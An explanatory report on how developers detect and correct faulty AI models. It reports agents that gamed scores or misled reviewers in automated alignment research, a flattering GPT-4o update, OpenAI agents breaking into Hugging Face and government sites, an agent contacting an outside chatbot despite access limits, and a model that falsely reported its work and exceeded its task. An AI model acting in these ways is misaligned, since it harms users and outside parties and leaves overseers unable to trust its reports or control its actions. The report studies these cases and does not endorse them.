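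In this arrangement people choose which failures to correct and how to measure them, and the agents do most of the remaining work. This allows correction without much inspection, because a method can raise the scores without anyone knowing what was wrong inside the model. People also couldn't check all 1,601 methods by rerunning them, so each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training, and other AI systems compared the paper with the code. A later check, also by AI, found cheating in 39 cases (2.4%). In most of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in a few it had tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. The true number could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, and it may overlook the same things in both jobs.

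*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research by AI agents could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. People would then be confident in a model that was still faulty. Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by studying only failures with good tests, and they acknowledge that their results may not extend to problems that are hard to measure. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Agents that work this fast could make known faults much easier to correct, but they can't target a fault that nobody has written a test for.

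### New instructions and a return to the old GPT-4o

Most chatbots receive a *system prompt*, written instructions that the developer places before the conversation. Changing it is quick, needs no training and is easy to undo. But the weights stay the same, and instructions can have unintended effects. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, an instruction during training presented the bad behaviour as acceptable, which kept it from spreading to ordinary conversations. Later instructions with similar wording could bring the behaviour back, even when they meant the opposite.

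OpenAI used new instructions as a stopgap in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to VentureBeat (2025), many users complained that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions. In OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update started to reach users on Thursday 24 April and had reached everyone by Friday. By Sunday the company could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

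The testing before release had looked good, but none of the tests a model must pass before release checked for flattery. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. People tend to like flattery, so this trial was badly suited to finding the fault. OpenAI judged such trials using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the model's training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

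OpenAI already had written rules against flattery in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the new model's goals clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted. Developers have to train a language model to follow their rules, and the training may not work, whereas a program like Robodebt's carries out the rule written into it, even if the rule is bad.

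OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o before it fully understood the fault. When it published its account on 2 May, users already had the old version back, but OpenAI had only an early theory that several changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the training that kept flattery in check. It was also easier to trust the rollback than a new round of training, because people had used the old version for weeks and knew roughly how it behaved. Knight Capital's rollback failed because its old software had the same fault, but the earlier GPT-4o was much less prone to flattery.

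Speed mattered because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company could replace the model for all of them because it ran on computers OpenAI controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a better version, but it can't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

### Incidents and a cancelled release in 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. By then the attack had been over for a week, so OpenAI could no longer prevent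 it by switching the agents off, which is the problem Wiener described.

Other incidents emerged later. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive methods on websites of the Australian government and the United Nations. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that an experimental model had gained access to an Australian health database, and that OpenAI said its review of past tests might uncover more incidents.

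OpenAI responded more quickly in September, when an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot despite limits on its internet access. Press Trust of India dates the contact to 20 September and reports that OpenAI stopped the training run. By 25 September the company had also paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to the summer's incidents.

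| Event | When it began | Who noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Users and OpenAI, by 27 April | New instructions on 27 April; old version restored by about 29 April |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July | OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Contact with an outside chatbot | 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | Training run stopped; wider pause by 25 September |
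| Faults in GPT-6.1 Astra | Before release | OpenAI's internal testers | Release cancelled, as OpenAI announced on 28 September |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the only case in the table in which people found the problem before it affected anyone outside the company. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. It wrote better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and could do more complicated work by itself. But in internal tests it sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and sometimes went beyond its authorized task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

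Cancelling a release is the least precise correction, because it also gives up everything the model does well. Its effect is easy to confirm, since a model that nobody can use can't mislead anyone. GPT-6.1 Astra had not reached the public, so OpenAI could cancel it without taking away anything customers relied on. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks already use would be harder.

The cancellation also leaves the fault uncorrected. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI is investigating the causes and hopes to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model. If the faults came from training done after the base model was built, better training might avoid them. OpenAI's testers would still have to find out whether the new model had stopped giving false reports of its work altogether or only in situations like those tested.
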